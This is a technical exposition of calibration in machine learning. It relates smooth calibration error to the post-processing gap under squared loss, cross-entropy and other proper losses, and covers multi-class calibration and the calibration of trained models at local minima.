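Both logistic gaps are roughly as large as the smCE (0.012 and 0.030), and far larger than its square. This is because the proof of the lower bound replaces E[h²] with 1, which is exact for the constant bet in the coin example but too large when the best bet is small. If we keep E[h²], the best step size is β/E[h²], provided this is at most 1, and the reduction is β²/E[h²]. In the three-point example, the errors average zero, so adding a constant to h leaves β unchanged, and we can choose h to be 0.127 at the outer predictions and −0.254 at the middle one. Then E[h²] is 0.032, and a step size of 0.94 reproduces the required shifts exactly.

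A uniform bias in the predictions is thus the hardest kind of miscalibration to detect from the loss. Overstating every probability by 0.01 produces an smCE of 0.01 but raises the squared loss by only 0.0001.

### In what sense the condition is minimal

A small gap is both necessary and sufficient for a small smCE. It is necessary because if smCE is at most δ, the gap is at most 2δ. Any training method that reliably produces calibrated predictors must therefore produce predictors with a small gap.

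The two directions differ in strength, however. A gap of γ guarantees only that smCE lies between γ/2 and √γ, so the condition is minimal up to a square. Guaranteeing an smCE of at most 0.01 requires a gap of at most 0.0001, because a looser limit would admit a predictor that misstates a coin's probability of heads by slightly more than 0.01.

The excess squared loss over f* gave the same square-root bound for ECE, but it is much harder to make small than the gap. The gap never exceeds the excess loss, because no post-processing can do better than f*, and it can be far smaller. For example, the base-rate predictor, which gives every patient 0.5, has an excess loss of 0.09 and a gap of zero.

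Błasiok and colleagues describe a small gap as a form of local optimality. It means that no allowed post-processing of f reduces the loss by much, even if other predictors have a much lower loss. A zero gradient in the parameters is a different condition, because it concerns only the changes that a particular model can make.

The theorem therefore applies to a finished predictor, regardless of how it was produced, and does not establish that any given family or algorithm yields one with a small gap. The best logistic model for the three-point example has the lowest loss in its family, yet its gap is 0.028, because applying the κ that would improve it gives a predictor outside the family.

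### What a small smooth calibration error is worth to a decision-maker

A predictor that passes this test can still be unsafe to act on. Hartline, Wu and Yang (2025), in *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making*, describe a forecaster who predicts a 50.01 per cent chance of rain on half of the days, which all stay dry, and a 49.99 per cent chance on the other half, when it always rains. This is the two-point example with the labels swapped. The smCE is about 0.00005 and the gap is about 0.0001, but the ECE is 0.5001.

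Suppose someone receives a payoff of 1 for carrying an umbrella on a wet day or leaving it at home on a dry one, and 0 otherwise. If they trust the forecast, they carry the umbrella when the forecast chance of rain exceeds 50 per cent, and they are wrong every day. Replacing each forecast v with 1 − v would make the same rule right every day, but it would lower the squared loss by only 0.0002, because both versions of the forecast stay close to 1/2.

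Any decision problem of this kind corresponds to a proper loss, because a decision-maker who responds optimally to a stated probability does best when that probability is true. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes two benefits of perfect calibration. There are "no surprises", because the decision-maker's actual average loss equals the loss that the predictions imply, and "no regrets", because no other way of responding to the predictions would have done better.

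Hu and Wu (2024) turned regret into a measure of miscalibration, the calibration decision loss. It is the most that a person can lose by trusting the predictions instead of responding to them in the best possible way, in the worst case over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. Gopalan and Hu present a proof that it lies between ECE² and 2·ECE, with examples near both ends:

- If f always predicts 1/2 and the true frequency is 1/2 + ε, a person who has to guess the label may guess 0 every time. Guessing 1 would be right more often by 2ε, so the calibration decision loss is twice the ECE.
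- If the predictions are spread evenly between ε and 1 and each is too high by ε, the calibration decision loss is only about ε². A person with a threshold for acting goes wrong only when the prediction is above the threshold by less than ε. This happens in a fraction of about ε of cases, and each such mistake costs little.

#### Adding noise

Random noise can convert a small smCE into a small ECE. Add to each prediction a number drawn uniformly between −σ and σ, with σ at most 1, and move any result outside the interval from 0 to 1 to the nearer endpoint. Let g be any bet on the noisy prediction with values between −1 and 1, however abruptly it changes. Averaged over the noise, g becomes a function G of the original prediction. The ranges of noise around two predictions at a small distance d overlap except for a fraction d/(2σ) of their length, so G changes by at most d/σ. The function σG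 is therefore 1-Lipschitz, and

E[(y − f(x))G(f(x))] ≤ smCE(f)/σ.

The noise also moves each prediction by at most σ/2 on average. Since ECE is the value of the best bet, the noisy predictor satisfies

ECE ≤ smCE(f)/σ + σ/2.

Choosing σ = √(2·smCE(f)) makes the right-hand side equal to √(2·smCE(f)). An smCE of 0.0001 thus becomes an ECE of at most about 0.014.

With σ = 0.01, the person with the umbrella is right on 49.5 per cent of days instead of none. Reversing the noisy forecast would raise this to 50.5 per cent, so the regret falls from 1 to 0.01. The regret falls partly because the noise destroys information, since reversing the original forecast would have been right every time.

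Gopalan and colleagues (2026) point out that, for any single prediction, rounding to the nearest point of a randomly shifted grid with spacing 2σ gives the same distribution as adding uniform noise. The common practice of binning predictions is therefore close to a method with a guarantee. In their work on distance from calibration, Błasiok and colleagues similarly advise users of binned ECE to shift all the bin boundaries together by a random amount and add the average bin width to the result, which gives an upper bound on the true distance from calibration.

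Using noise to bound ECE in terms of the gap takes a square root twice, so the gap must be very small. Guaranteeing an ECE of 0.01 this way requires an smCE of 0.00005, and hence a gap of 0.0000000025.

The requirement is far milder if the predictor's bias, e(v) = E[y | f(x) = v] − v, is itself a 1-Lipschitz function. Then e is one of the bets that smCE considers, and

ECE(f)² ≤ E[e(f(x))²] ≤ smCE(f)

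without any noise. Hartline and colleagues credit a bound of this kind to Błasiok and colleagues. Moreover, v + e(v) is then an allowed post-processing, so the gap equals the whole calibration term and ECE is at most √gap. A gap of 0.0001 is then enough for an ECE of 0.01. The three-point logistic model meets this condition. The two-point predictor does not, because its bias jumps from almost −1/2 to almost 1/2.

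#### Guarantees for every decision

Hartline and colleagues prove that adding suitable noise to the predictions reduces both ECE and the calibration decision loss to O(√ε), where ε is the (lower) distance from calibration. They also prove that, in any decision with bounded payoffs, the noisy predictor loses at most O(√ε) compared with any perfectly calibrated predictor within ε of the original. No method that uses the predictions but not the outcomes can improve on this order. They construct a case in which every such method loses at least √ε/2, because the nearby calibrated predictor contains information about the outcomes that the original lacks.

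This limits a forecaster who faces an adversary and first makes the distance from calibration small, then adds noise. Over T days, no forecaster can guarantee a distance below the order of T^(−2/3), so this approach cannot bring the calibration decision loss below the order of T^(−1/3). An algorithm by Hu and Wu directly targets the calibration decision loss and brings it down to roughly T^(−1/2).

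The 2026 paper by Gopalan and colleagues extends the guarantee to arbitrary post-processing. For every bounded proper loss and every κ, applying κ to the noisy predictions lowers the loss by at most a constant times

σ + smCE(f)/σ,

which is of order √smCE(f) for the best σ. They give an example in which the reduction really is this large, so the bound is tight up to the constant. The comparison must be between κ applied to noisy predictions and the noisy predictions themselves. With the reversed umbrella forecast, adding noise to only one side of the comparison leaves a difference of about 1/2. They also improve the comparison with calibrated predictors. If W is the earth mover's distance to the calibrated benchmark, the penalty for that distance is of order W, whereas the bound they derive from Hartline and colleagues' theorem has W/σ.

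Gopalan and colleagues show in their 2025 paper that considering only Lipschitz post-processings, as the gap does, is not enough to avoid noise if the guarantee has to cover every proper loss. No finite number of samples suffices to tell a perfectly calibrated predictor from one that a Lipschitz κ could improve substantially under some proper loss. A Lipschitz function can still cross a decision threshold many times by oscillating slightly around it, and the resulting decisions can follow almost any pattern. If the losses must also be Lipschitz in the prediction, the largest possible improvement is small exactly when smCE is small, up to a square. People whose losses vary gradually with the forecast can therefore rely on a small smCE without adding noise.

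For sharp decisions, the same paper recommends restricting κ to non-decreasing functions, which need not be Lipschitz. Such a function crosses any threshold at most once, so a moderate sample is enough to estimate the largest improvement over all bounded proper losses. Isotonic regression, a standard recalibration method, finds the non-decreasing κ with the lowest squared loss on a sample. Gopalan and colleagues prove that, with enough data, this κ does nearly as well on every bounded proper loss as the best non-decreasing κ for that loss.

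## Does the equivalence hold for cross-entropy, other losses and many classes?

Most classifiers are trained with cross-entropy instead of squared loss, and many have more than two classes. The exact equivalence, which allows every post-processing, covers any strictly proper loss. The approximate version needs more care because its proof expands a square and relies on the loss being bounded. Cross-entropy is unbounded, since the loss for predicting v when the label is 1 is log(1/v), which grows without limit as v approaches 0.

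### Why direct substitution fails

Błasiok and colleagues show the problem with two equally likely inputs whose true probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9. The predictor outputs ε on one and 1 − ε on the other, so it is overconfident about both. Its smCE is

½(0.1 − ε)(1 − 2ε),

which tends to 0.05 as ε shrinks. Now measure the post-processing gap with cross-entropy in place of squared loss, but with the same allowed functions κ. One of them maps the two predictions to 0.1 and 0.9, which gives the lowest possible loss, 0.325. The original loss is about 0.1·ln(1/ε), so the gap is about 1.06 when ε is one in a million and grows without limit as ε falls.

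The upper bound, gap ≤ 2·smCE, therefore fails, even with a larger constant and even when smCE is small. If every input has a true probability of 0.001 and a prediction of ε, the smCE stays below 0.001 but the gap grows without bound as ε approaches 0. With this definition, a nearly calibrated predictor could be very far from locally optimal.

The remedy is to post-process the logit, ln(v/(1 − v)), instead of the probability v. This also suits neural networks better. As *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error* (2025) points out, many models learn a logit and apply σ only at the end, so any added layers would act on the logit. Every proper loss has a coordinate that can be used in the same way.

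### Writing a proper loss as a convex function

Since y is 0 or 1, any loss at all can be written as

ℓ(y, v) = ℓ(0, v) − y·[ℓ(0, v) − ℓ(1, v)].

The bracket is the dual prediction, t = ℓ(0, v) − ℓ(1, v). If the loss is proper, t also determines the remaining term ℓ(0, v). Suppose that two predictions had the same t but different values of ℓ(0, v). One of them would then cost more than the other whichever label occurred, so it could never be the best prediction, and properness says that every v is a best prediction when the true probability is v. We can therefore write ℓ(0, v) = ψ(t) for some function ψ, and

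ℓ(y, v) = ψ(t) − yt.

To see that ψ is convex, recall that H(v) is the expected loss of a forecaster who truthfully reports v. Properness implies that H(v) is the minimum of ψ(t) − vt over the available values of t. Each of these expressions is a straight line in v, and a minimum of straight lines is concave, which is why −H is convex. Reversing the relation gives

ψ(t) = max over v of [vt + H(v)].

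This is a maximum of straight lines in t whose slopes v lie between 0 and 1. So ψ is convex, its slope lies between 0 and 1, and the formula extends it to every real t. When t is the dual prediction of v, the line with slope v attains the maximum, so ψ′(t) = v wherever ψ is differentiable. Differentiating ψ therefore converts a dual prediction back into a probability.

For squared loss, t = v² − (1 − v)² = 2v − 1. For cross-entropy, t = ln(1/(1 − v)) − ln(1/v), which is the logit.

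| Loss | Dual prediction t | ψ(t) | ψ′(t) | Steepest slope of ψ′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 2v − 1 | (t + 1)²/4 for t from −1 to 1 | (t + 1)/2 | 1/2 |
| Cross-entropy | ln(v/(1 − v)) | ln(1 + e^t) | σ(t) | 1/4 |

For squared loss, ψ(t) = 0 when t < −1 and ψ(t) = t when t > 1. The last column gives the smoothness constant λ. A function ψ is λ-smooth if ψ′ is λ-Lipschitz, so changing the dual prediction by some amount changes the probability by at most λ times that amount.

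### The theorem for smooth losses

Let g(x) be the dual prediction for input x, so that f(x) = ψ′(g(x)). Błasiok and colleagues define two quantities:

- The dual post-processing gap is the largest reduction in population loss from replacing g(x) with g(x) + η(g(x)), where η is 1-Lipschitz and never exceeds 1/λ in size.
- The dual smooth calibration error, or dual smCE, is the largest value of |E[(y − f(x)) h(g(x))]| over λ-Lipschitz functions h from the real line to [−1, 1].

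For every λ-smooth ψ, every predictor and every distribution,

(dual smCE)²/2 ≤ λ · (dual gap) ≤ dual smCE.

The proof uses convexity for one side and smoothness for the other. Take an allowed h and a number β between −1/λ and 1/λ, and replace g with g + βh(g). This update is allowed, because βh is 1-Lipschitz and at most 1/λ in size. Conversely, every allowed η has this form, with β = 1/λ and h = λη. The loss on one example falls by

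ψ(g) − ψ(g + βh) + yβh.

A convex function lies above its tangent line, and the slope of ψ at g is f. Smoothness limits how far above the line it can rise:

fβh ≤ ψ(g + βh) − ψ(g) ≤ fβh + λβ²h²/2.

Substituting these bounds, averaging over examples and using h² ≤ 1 gives

βE[(y − f)h] − λβ²/2 ≤ reduction in loss ≤ βE[(y − f)h].

Since |β| is at most 1/λ, the right-hand side is at most (dual smCE)/λ, which proves the upper bound. Setting β = E[(y − f)h]/λ makes the left-hand side E[(y − f)h]²/(2λ), and maximising over h proves the lower bound.

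Setting λ = 1/2 gives the earlier theorem for squared loss. The dual prediction t = 2v − 1 stretches distances by a factor of 2, so a ½-Lipschitz function of t is a 1-Lipschitz function of v, and the dual smCE equals the ordinary smCE. The dual gap also equals the ordinary gap, because moving t outside [−1, 1] never lowers the loss.

For other losses, the dual smCE can be larger than smCE but never smaller, because any 1-Lipschitz function h of the probability is a λ-Lipschitz function h(ψ′(t)) of t. A small dual gap therefore guarantees a small smCE under any smooth proper loss.

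### Cross-entropy

For cross-entropy λ is 1/4, which gives

2·(dual smCE)² ≤ dual gap ≤ 4·(dual smCE).

The allowed updates change a logit by at most 4, which multiplies or divides the odds by at most e⁴, or about 55. In the example with true probabilities 0.1 and 0.9, the best allowed update moves both logits 4 closer to zero, and the dual gap tends to 0.4 as ε shrinks. The dual smCE tends to 0.1, so the upper bound holds with equality in the limit. Without the cap of 4, a 1-Lipschitz update could bring even an extreme logit back to its correct value, and the gap would tend to infinity.

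Błasiok and colleagues show that the constant in the lower bound is also the best possible. Predicting 0.51 for a fair coin gives an smCE of 0.01 and a dual gap of 0.0002. Guaranteeing an smCE of at most 0.01 therefore requires a dual gap of at most 0.0002, so cross-entropy is about as insensitive to a uniform bias as squared loss.

The logistic model with three equally likely inputs has logits of −2, 0 and 2, and the true probabilities are 0.238, 0.262 and 1. Platt scaling cannot lower the loss, but a Lipschitz update can also change the logits nonlinearly. The best such update maps them to about −1.16, −0.84 and 3.16, which lowers the cross-entropy from 0.475 to 0.390. The dual gap is therefore 0.085, which lies between the theorem's bounds of 0.003 and 0.159 for a dual smCE of 0.040.

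#### From the ordinary error back to the dual gap

Nothing so far rules out a predictor with a tiny smCE and a large dual gap. Błasiok and Nakkiran (2023), in *Smooth ECE*, closed this direction for cross-entropy by proving that

smCE ≥ c · (dual smCE)²

for some positive constant c. Together with the upper bound on the dual gap, this means that the gap is at most of order √smCE. The equivalence with ordinary smooth calibration thus survives, with a weaker exponent than for squared loss.

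Some weakening is unavoidable, because logits magnify differences between small probabilities. Suppose that a medical test predicts a risk of 1 in 200,000 for half of the patients, whose true risk is 2 per cent, and a risk of 2 per cent for the other half, whose true risk is zero. The two predictions are only 0.02 apart, so the smCE is about 0.0002. Their logits are more than 8 apart, which is far enough for a ¼-Lipschitz function to go from 1 to −1, so the dual smCE is about 0.02. The dual gap is about 0.05, whereas the gap in squared loss is only 0.0003. Cross-entropy is sensitive to relative error, and a prediction of 1 in 200,000 for a 1-in-50 risk is too low by a factor of 4,000, even though the absolute error is only about 0.02.

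### Test functions that also depend on the input

The proof uses the size of h but never its Lipschitz constant, except to match the two definitions. It also never requires h to depend on the prediction alone. Błasiok and colleagues therefore state a general form. Let W be any collection of functions w(x, t) with values between −1 and 1, and define

- the calibration error for W as the largest |E[(y − f(x)) w(x, g(x))]| over w in W;
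- the gap for W as the largest reduction in loss from replacing g(x) with g(x) + βw(x, g(x)), over w in W and |β| ≤ 1/λ.

The same inequalities hold between them:

(error for W)²/2 ≤ λ · (gap for W) ≤ error for W.

The choice of W determines which property the theorem characterises. Functions of t alone give calibration, and functions of x alone give multiaccuracy. Products c(x)h(t), where c is 1 for members of some group and 0 for everyone else, give multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018. A predictor is multicalibrated for a collection of groups if it is calibrated within each group as well as overall. By the theorem, a predictor is close to multicalibrated exactly when no adjustment based on group membership and the current prediction would lower its loss much.

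Suppose there are two equally large groups in which 30 and 70 per cent of people have label 1, and a predictor gives everyone 0.5. The predictor is perfectly calibrated, so applying a function to its predictions cannot lower its loss. But its error measured with the indicator of the first group is 0.1, so the theorem guarantees a cross-entropy gap of at least 0.02. Lowering the logit by 0.85 in that group corrects the predictions there and reduces the loss by 0.041.

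The first-order equations of logistic regression are another special case, in which W consists of the features, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. Adding βx_j to the logit gives another logistic model, so the gap for W is zero at the minimum. The error is therefore zero too.

The guarantee is again weaker for small groups, because an error of α for W allows a bias of α/q within a group that makes up a fraction q of the population.

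### Losses outside the theorem

#### Proper losses that are not smooth

Błasiok and colleagues say that the smoothness condition holds for every proper loss of interest, but properness alone does not imply it. In terms of probabilities, ψ is λ-smooth exactly when predicting v instead of the true probability p costs at least

(p − v)²/(2λ)

in extra expected loss. For cross-entropy this cost is 2(p − v)², which is Pinsker's inequality.

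A strictly proper loss can violate the condition by being too flat near its minimum. Every differentiable, strictly convex choice of −H gives a strictly proper loss, including −H(v) = (v − ½)⁴. For a fair coin, predicting ½ + δ gives an expected loss only 3δ⁴ higher than predicting ½. When δ = 0.01, the difference is 0.00000003, compared with 0.0001 for squared loss. The exact minimiser is still the true probability, but a training run that stopped within a millionth of the minimum loss could leave a noticeable bias.

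The loss that equals 1 when the prediction is on the wrong side of ½ is a more extreme case. Its dual prediction is −1 for every v below ½ and 1 for every v above it, so it contains no information about v except which side of ½ v is on.

#### Improper losses

With an improper loss, even unlimited data and a perfect optimiser can produce miscalibrated predictions. A widely used example is focal loss, which charges

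−(1 − v)^γ · log v

when the predictor gives probability v to the class that occurs. The factor (1 − v)^γ reduces the weight of examples that the model already classifies confidently, and γ = 0 gives cross-entropy. Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020), in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, proved that the minimiser still ranks the most probable class first, but that the loss is not strictly proper for any γ above 0. With two classes, the minimiser is always underconfident unless the true probability is 0, ½ or 1.

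Both halves of the equivalence then fail. With γ = 1, a prediction of 0.80 minimises the expected focal loss for an event whose true probability is 0.92. A model that correctly predicts 0.92 could therefore lower its loss by switching to 0.80, where it would be miscalibrated but unable to lower its loss further.

The distortion is predictable, however, and so reversible. Charoenphakdee and colleagues derive a formula that recovers the true probabilities from the minimiser. For two classes, setting the derivative of the expected focal loss to zero gives

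p/(1 − p) = [v/(1 − v)] · [a(1 − v)/a(v)], where a(v) = (1 − v)^γ − γ(1 − v)^(γ−1) v log v.

With γ = 1 this maps 0.80 back to 0.92. Focal loss is thus a proper loss of the corrected probability. Such losses are called proper composite. The link maps a probability to the model's output, and the inverse link maps the output back to a probability. The ordinary logistic loss is also composite, with σ as the inverse link. The theorem applies to the corrected predictions if the underlying proper loss is smooth. Bao and Charoenphakdee (2025) show in *Calm Composite Losses* that several other losses are improper but become strictly proper composite with suitable links. Hinge loss, which support vector machines use, however, has no such link, because its minimiser does not determine the true probability.

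The correction does not always help in practice. When Charoenphakdee and colleagues applied it to image classifiers trained with focal loss, the correction substantially lowered the ECE on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, but raised it for standard training on CIFAR-10, a smaller dataset of everyday objects. Their explanation is that networks tend to overfit and become overconfident on new data, which the underconfidence from focal loss can partly cancel. Viacheslav Komisarenko gives a similar account in *Improving calibration by relating focal loss, temperature scaling, and properness* (AIhub, 2024). He also finds that, for two classes, the correction is close to multiplying the logit by a constant, which for γ = 1 lies between about 1.65 and 2. Good calibration from focal loss would then depend on the overconfidence and underconfidence being similar in size, and there is no reason to expect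 this on a new dataset.

### More than two classes

With K classes, a prediction is a list v of K probabilities that sum to 1, and the label y is a list with 1 for the class that occurs and 0 elsewhere. The strictest definition, canonical or full calibration, is E[y | v] = v, which means that among inputs that receive the same list, each class occurs with its stated probability. Two common weaker definitions are class-wise calibration, which treats each class separately, and confidence calibration, which considers only the probability of the class that the model ranks first.

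Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum (2024) warn in *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* that the weaker guarantees can fail when classes are combined. A model may be class-wise calibrated for cats and for dogs, yet adding the two probabilities may give a miscalibrated probability that the image shows an animal. The table gives an example with three equally common types of image. Each cell shows the prediction, with the true frequency in brackets.

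| Image type | Cat | Dog | Car | Truck | Animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 (0.4) | 0.3 (0.4) | 0.2 (0.1) | 0.2 (0.1) | 0.6 (0.8) |
| B | 0.3 (0.2) | 0.1 (0.1) | 0.2 (0.3) | 0.4 (0.4) | 0.4 (0.3) |
| C | 0.1 (0.1) | 0.3 (0.2) | 0.4 (0.4) | 0.2 (0.3) | 0.4 (0.3) |

Every class is calibrated on its own. For instance, types A and B both receive 0.3 for cat, and 30 per cent of the two types combined are cats. But when the model implies a 60 per cent chance of an animal, the true frequency of animals is 80 per cent.

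#### Weighted calibration and the multi-class theorem

Weighted calibration, a definition from *Low-Degree Multicalibration*, covers all of these cases. For a collection W of functions that assign a weight to each class, the error is the largest value of

|E[⟨w(v), y − v⟩]|,

where the angle brackets multiply the two lists entry by entry and add the results. Allowing all weights between −1 and 1 gives the multi-class ECE. Weights that are nonzero for one class and depend only on its probability give class-wise calibration. In the table, a weight of 1 on both cat and dog when their probabilities sum to 0.6 exposes an error of 0.2/3, or about 0.067.

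The dual form extends in the same way, so a proper loss becomes ψ(z) − ⟨y, z⟩, where z is a list of K dual predictions. For cross-entropy, z contains the logarithms of the probabilities, ψ(z) = log(e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_K)), and the derivative of ψ is the softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities. Adding βw to z multiplies the probability of each class i by e^(βwᵢ) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

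Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, prove the quantitative theorem in this setting, for use with language models. If ψ is λ-smooth and each list of weights has length at most 1 (the square root of its summed squares), then

(error for W)²/2 ≤ λ · (gap for W) ≤ error for W.

The proof is the same as for two classes, except that inner products replace products, and the weights may again depend on the input. The number of classes, K, does not appear in the bounds.

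Nakkiran and colleagues take λ = 1/4 for cross-entropy, but the correct constant is 1/2 when length is measured this way. For example, with two classes, each with probability 1/2, raising one logit and lowering the other by the same amount changes the probabilities twice as fast as λ = 1/4 allows. The constant 1/4 does hold when the weights change only one class's logit for each input, as in confidence calibration. For general weights the bounds become error² ≤ gap ≤ 2·error, so the equivalence still holds with different constants.

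#### The cost of full calibration

The theorem holds for any W, so it also covers full calibration. But nobody can check the condition with a realistic amount of data. Gopalan and colleagues prove that distinguishing a perfectly calibrated predictor from one far from calibrated takes a number of samples exponential in K.

The argument uses a very large set of prediction lists that are all far apart. In one world, a new label is drawn from the stated probabilities each time a list appears, so the predictor is perfectly calibrated. In the other, each list has a single fixed label, drawn once from the same probabilities. The two worlds look identical until some list appears twice. By the birthday paradox, the number of samples this takes is about the square root of the number of lists, which is 2⁵⁰ samples for 2¹⁰⁰ lists.

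Lipschitz test functions solve the estimation problem for two classes but not for many. Only a few numbers between 0 and 1 can be far apart, but the number of lists of K probabilities that can be far apart grows exponentially with K, and a Lipschitz function can treat each of them separately. Gopalan and colleagues show that estimating the full multi-class version of smCE or the distance from calibration also requires a number of samples exponential in K.

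Always predicting the overall class frequencies is perfectly calibrated, so the difficulty lies in verifying or correcting an informative predictor. A practical guarantee must therefore use a smaller W. Gopalan and colleagues propose projected smooth calibration, in which each weight is a 1-Lipschitz function of a weighted sum of the K probabilities. If a predictor's error under this definition is small, the summed probability of every set of classes, such as the animals, has a small smCE. If the error is large, their algorithm finds weights that reveal it, and post-processing the predictions with these weights lowers the squared loss. For a fixed tolerance α, the running time and the number of samples are polynomial in K, though the exponent grows in proportion to 1/α.

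Replacing the Lipschitz functions with sharp thresholds would protect someone who acts whenever the probability of an animal exceeds 50 per cent. This needs only polynomially many samples, but Gopalan and colleagues show that no polynomial-time algorithm can do it if certain random constraint problems are as hard as researchers believe. The exponential sample bound for full calibration holds without any such assumption.

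## When is a local minimum in the parameters enough?

The equivalence compares a predictor with post-processed versions of itself, whereas training compares one setting of the parameters with another. Methods such as gradient descent settle near stationary points, where the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters is zero. Błasiok and colleagues distinguish a zero gradient from their own condition. The two differ in the three-point logistic model, where the gradient is zero but post-processing would still lower the loss. A zero gradient guarantees calibration only if small changes in the parameters can change the predictions in the same way as small post-processings.

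### Small updates to the function

Post-processing may change a logit by as much as 4, but it is enough to consider much smaller changes. The cross-entropy on one example, ln(1 + e^g) − yg, is a convex function of the logit g. Take any allowed update η, and let L(β) be the population loss of the model with logit g + βη(g). As an average of convex functions, L is convex in β, so for β between 0 and 1

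L(β) ≤ (1 − β)L(0) + βL(1), and therefore L(0) − L(β) ≥ β[L(0) − L(1)].

Thus, if a full update reduces the loss, so does every fraction of it. One hundredth of the update, for example, achieves at least one hundredth of the reduction.

Let r be at most 4. Suppose that no member of the family whose logits are all within r of g has a loss more than ε below that of g, and that the family contains the scaled updates g + βη(g) with β = r/4, which change no logit by more than r. Then the dual post-processing gap is at most 4ε/r. For example, if r is 0.1 and ε is 0.000001, the gap is at most 0.00004 and the dual smCE is at most 0.0045. If ε = 0, the gap is zero, so a local minimum in function space is perfectly calibrated however small the neighbourhood is. The same argument works for any proper loss in its dual form.

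Logistic regression fails this test because its family does not include the small updates. The update that improves the three-point model is not linear in x, so no fraction of it is linear either.

A neighbourhood in function space contains every member of the family with similar outputs. A local minimum in the parameters only guarantees that no nearby parameter setting has a lower loss. In a continuous model, nearby settings give similar outputs, but distant settings can too.

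### What a zero gradient implies

Let θ₁, …, θ_p be the parameters of a model with logit g(x). Differentiating the population cross-entropy with respect to θ_k gives

−E[(y − f(x)) ∂g(x)/∂θ_k].

At a stationary point, therefore, the errors y − f(x) are uncorrelated with each derivative ∂g/∂θ_k, and so with every linear combination of these derivatives. These combinations are the model's tangent functions, the changes in the logit that a small parameter step can make. In logistic regression, they are the weighted sums of the features and the constant 1.

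Kawaguchi, Huang and Kaelbling (2019) proved in *Every Local Minimum Value Is the Global Minimum Value of Induced Model* that, at every stationary point where the model is differentiable, the loss equals the lowest loss that any tangent function could achieve as the output. They assume that the loss is convex in the model's output and that the output is itself a tangent function, which is true of any network with an ordinary linear last layer. The result holds because the loss is convex over the set of tangent functions and its slope is zero in every direction within that set. The gap is therefore zero if g + η(g) is a tangent function for every allowed η.

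Real training stops with a small gradient, and tangent functions may only approximate the functions that define calibration. An approximate version, worked out here, allows for both. Suppose that the gradient has length at most γ, and consider one of the ¼-Lipschitz functions h that define the dual smCE. Let τ be a tangent function whose coefficients, taken as a list, have length at most C, and suppose that h(g(x)) and τ(x) differ by at most δ on average. Then

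|E[(y − f)h(g)]| ≤ |E[(y − f)τ]| + |E[(y − f)(h(g) − τ)]| ≤ Cγ + δ.

The first term is at most Cγ because E[(y − f)τ] is, up to sign, the inner product of the coefficients with the gradient. The second is at most δ because an error never exceeds 1 in size. If every allowed h has such a τ, then

dual smCE ≤ Cγ + δ.

With C = 50, a gradient of length 0.0001 and δ = 0.005, the dual smCE is at most 0.01. The ordinary smCE is no larger.

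A small gradient means little without a limit on C. Rewriting a parameter θ_k as φ/1000 divides the derivative by 1000 and multiplies the coefficient needed to produce the same tangent function by 1000, but it doesn't change the predictor or its calibration. Gradients can also be small because a model has saturated, which makes C large for the same reason.

We can reduce the term δ. Since h(g(x)) and τ(x) depend only on the input, we can replace y with f*(x) in the second expectation, which multiplies δ by the largest value of |f* − f|. In the three-point logistic model, γ is zero and the worst h is V-shaped in the logit. The closest combination of 1 and x differs from h by 0.5 at the middle input, so δ is 0.167. The prediction at that input is wrong by 0.238, and 0.238 × 0.167 = 0.040, which is exactly the model's dual smCE.

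#### Separable data

A different assumption turns a small gradient into a much stronger conclusion. Suppose that some tangent function τ, with coefficients of length at most 1, is at least μ wherever the label is 1 and at most −μ wherever it is 0. The error y − f is positive for label 1 and negative for label 0, so it always has the same sign as τ. Hence

μ·E|y − f| ≤ E[(y − f)τ] ≤ γ.

The average error is therefore at most γ/μ, and the dual smCE cannot exceed the average error.

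*Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error* uses this kind of argument to bound the training calibration error of two-layer networks trained by gradient descent. It relies on an earlier result for wide networks with suitably scaled outputs, which behave much like a model with fixed tangent functions. The paper describes y − f as the negative functional gradient, the direction of change in the logits, rather than the parameters, that reduces the loss fastest. The dual smCE is the largest correlation between this gradient and an allowed function of the logit. Calibration requires only these correlations to vanish, but the margin assumption forces the whole functional gradient to vanish and every prediction to approach its label, which is impossible if the labels are noisy given the input. The paper acknowledges that the assumption is strong for a property as weak as calibration.

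#### Rescaling in language models

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) applies a derivative argument to one test of calibration for language models. The test takes the set of texts to which a model assigns more than some threshold probability, and compares the model's total probability for that set with the true total. If we multiply the model's probability for each text in the set by s, and rescale all the probabilities to sum to 1, the derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to s at s = 1 is the model's total minus the true total. For example, if the model gives the set a probability of 0.6 and its true probability is 0.5, the derivative is 0.1, so reducing s slightly below 1 would lower the loss.

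They conclude that local optimisation should make the discrepancy small in any class of models powerful enough to approximate the rescaling. The calculation is exact, but the conclusion also requires some small parameter step to have roughly the same effect as the rescaling. The tangent functions at the point where training stops must therefore include an approximation of the rescaling. They also note that their test is weaker than ECE because it uses a single threshold.

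### Bad local minima in expressive families

A family can contain every post-processing of every member and still have miscalibrated local minima. To see this, add one hidden unit to the three-point logistic model, so that the logit is

g(x) = b + wx + v·max(0, ux + c).

The last term is a ReLU unit, which outputs zero whenever ux + c is negative. With the kink at x = 0, the model can assign any three logits to the inputs −1, 0 and 1, so the family is closed under every post-processing.

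Now set u = 1 and c = −2. The unit outputs zero at all three inputs, and still does after any small change to u and c. Near this setting the loss therefore depends only on b and w. If these have their best logistic values, no small change to the five parameters can lower the loss, so the model is at a local minimum, with a dual gap of 0.085.

With u = 2, c = −1 and v = 0, the same b and w give the same predictions. But the unit now outputs 1 at x = 1, where the prediction is 0.881 and the true probability is 1. The derivative of the loss with respect to v is (0.881 − 1)/3, or about −0.04, so gradient descent would increase v. The tangent functions include 1, x and a function that is nonzero only at x = 1, and every function on the three inputs is a linear combination of them. The same predictor can therefore be a local minimum at one parameter setting and not stationary at another, although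 its post-processing gap is the same at both.

The main theorem of Kawaguchi and colleagues strengthens their result for true local minima by adding tangent functions from nearby settings. A nearby setting that gives the same outputs has the same loss and is also a local minimum, so the errors must be uncorrelated with its tangent functions too. This helps when an active unit has an output weight of zero, because u and c can then change without affecting the predictions. It does not help with the inactive unit, whose output is zero at all nearby settings.

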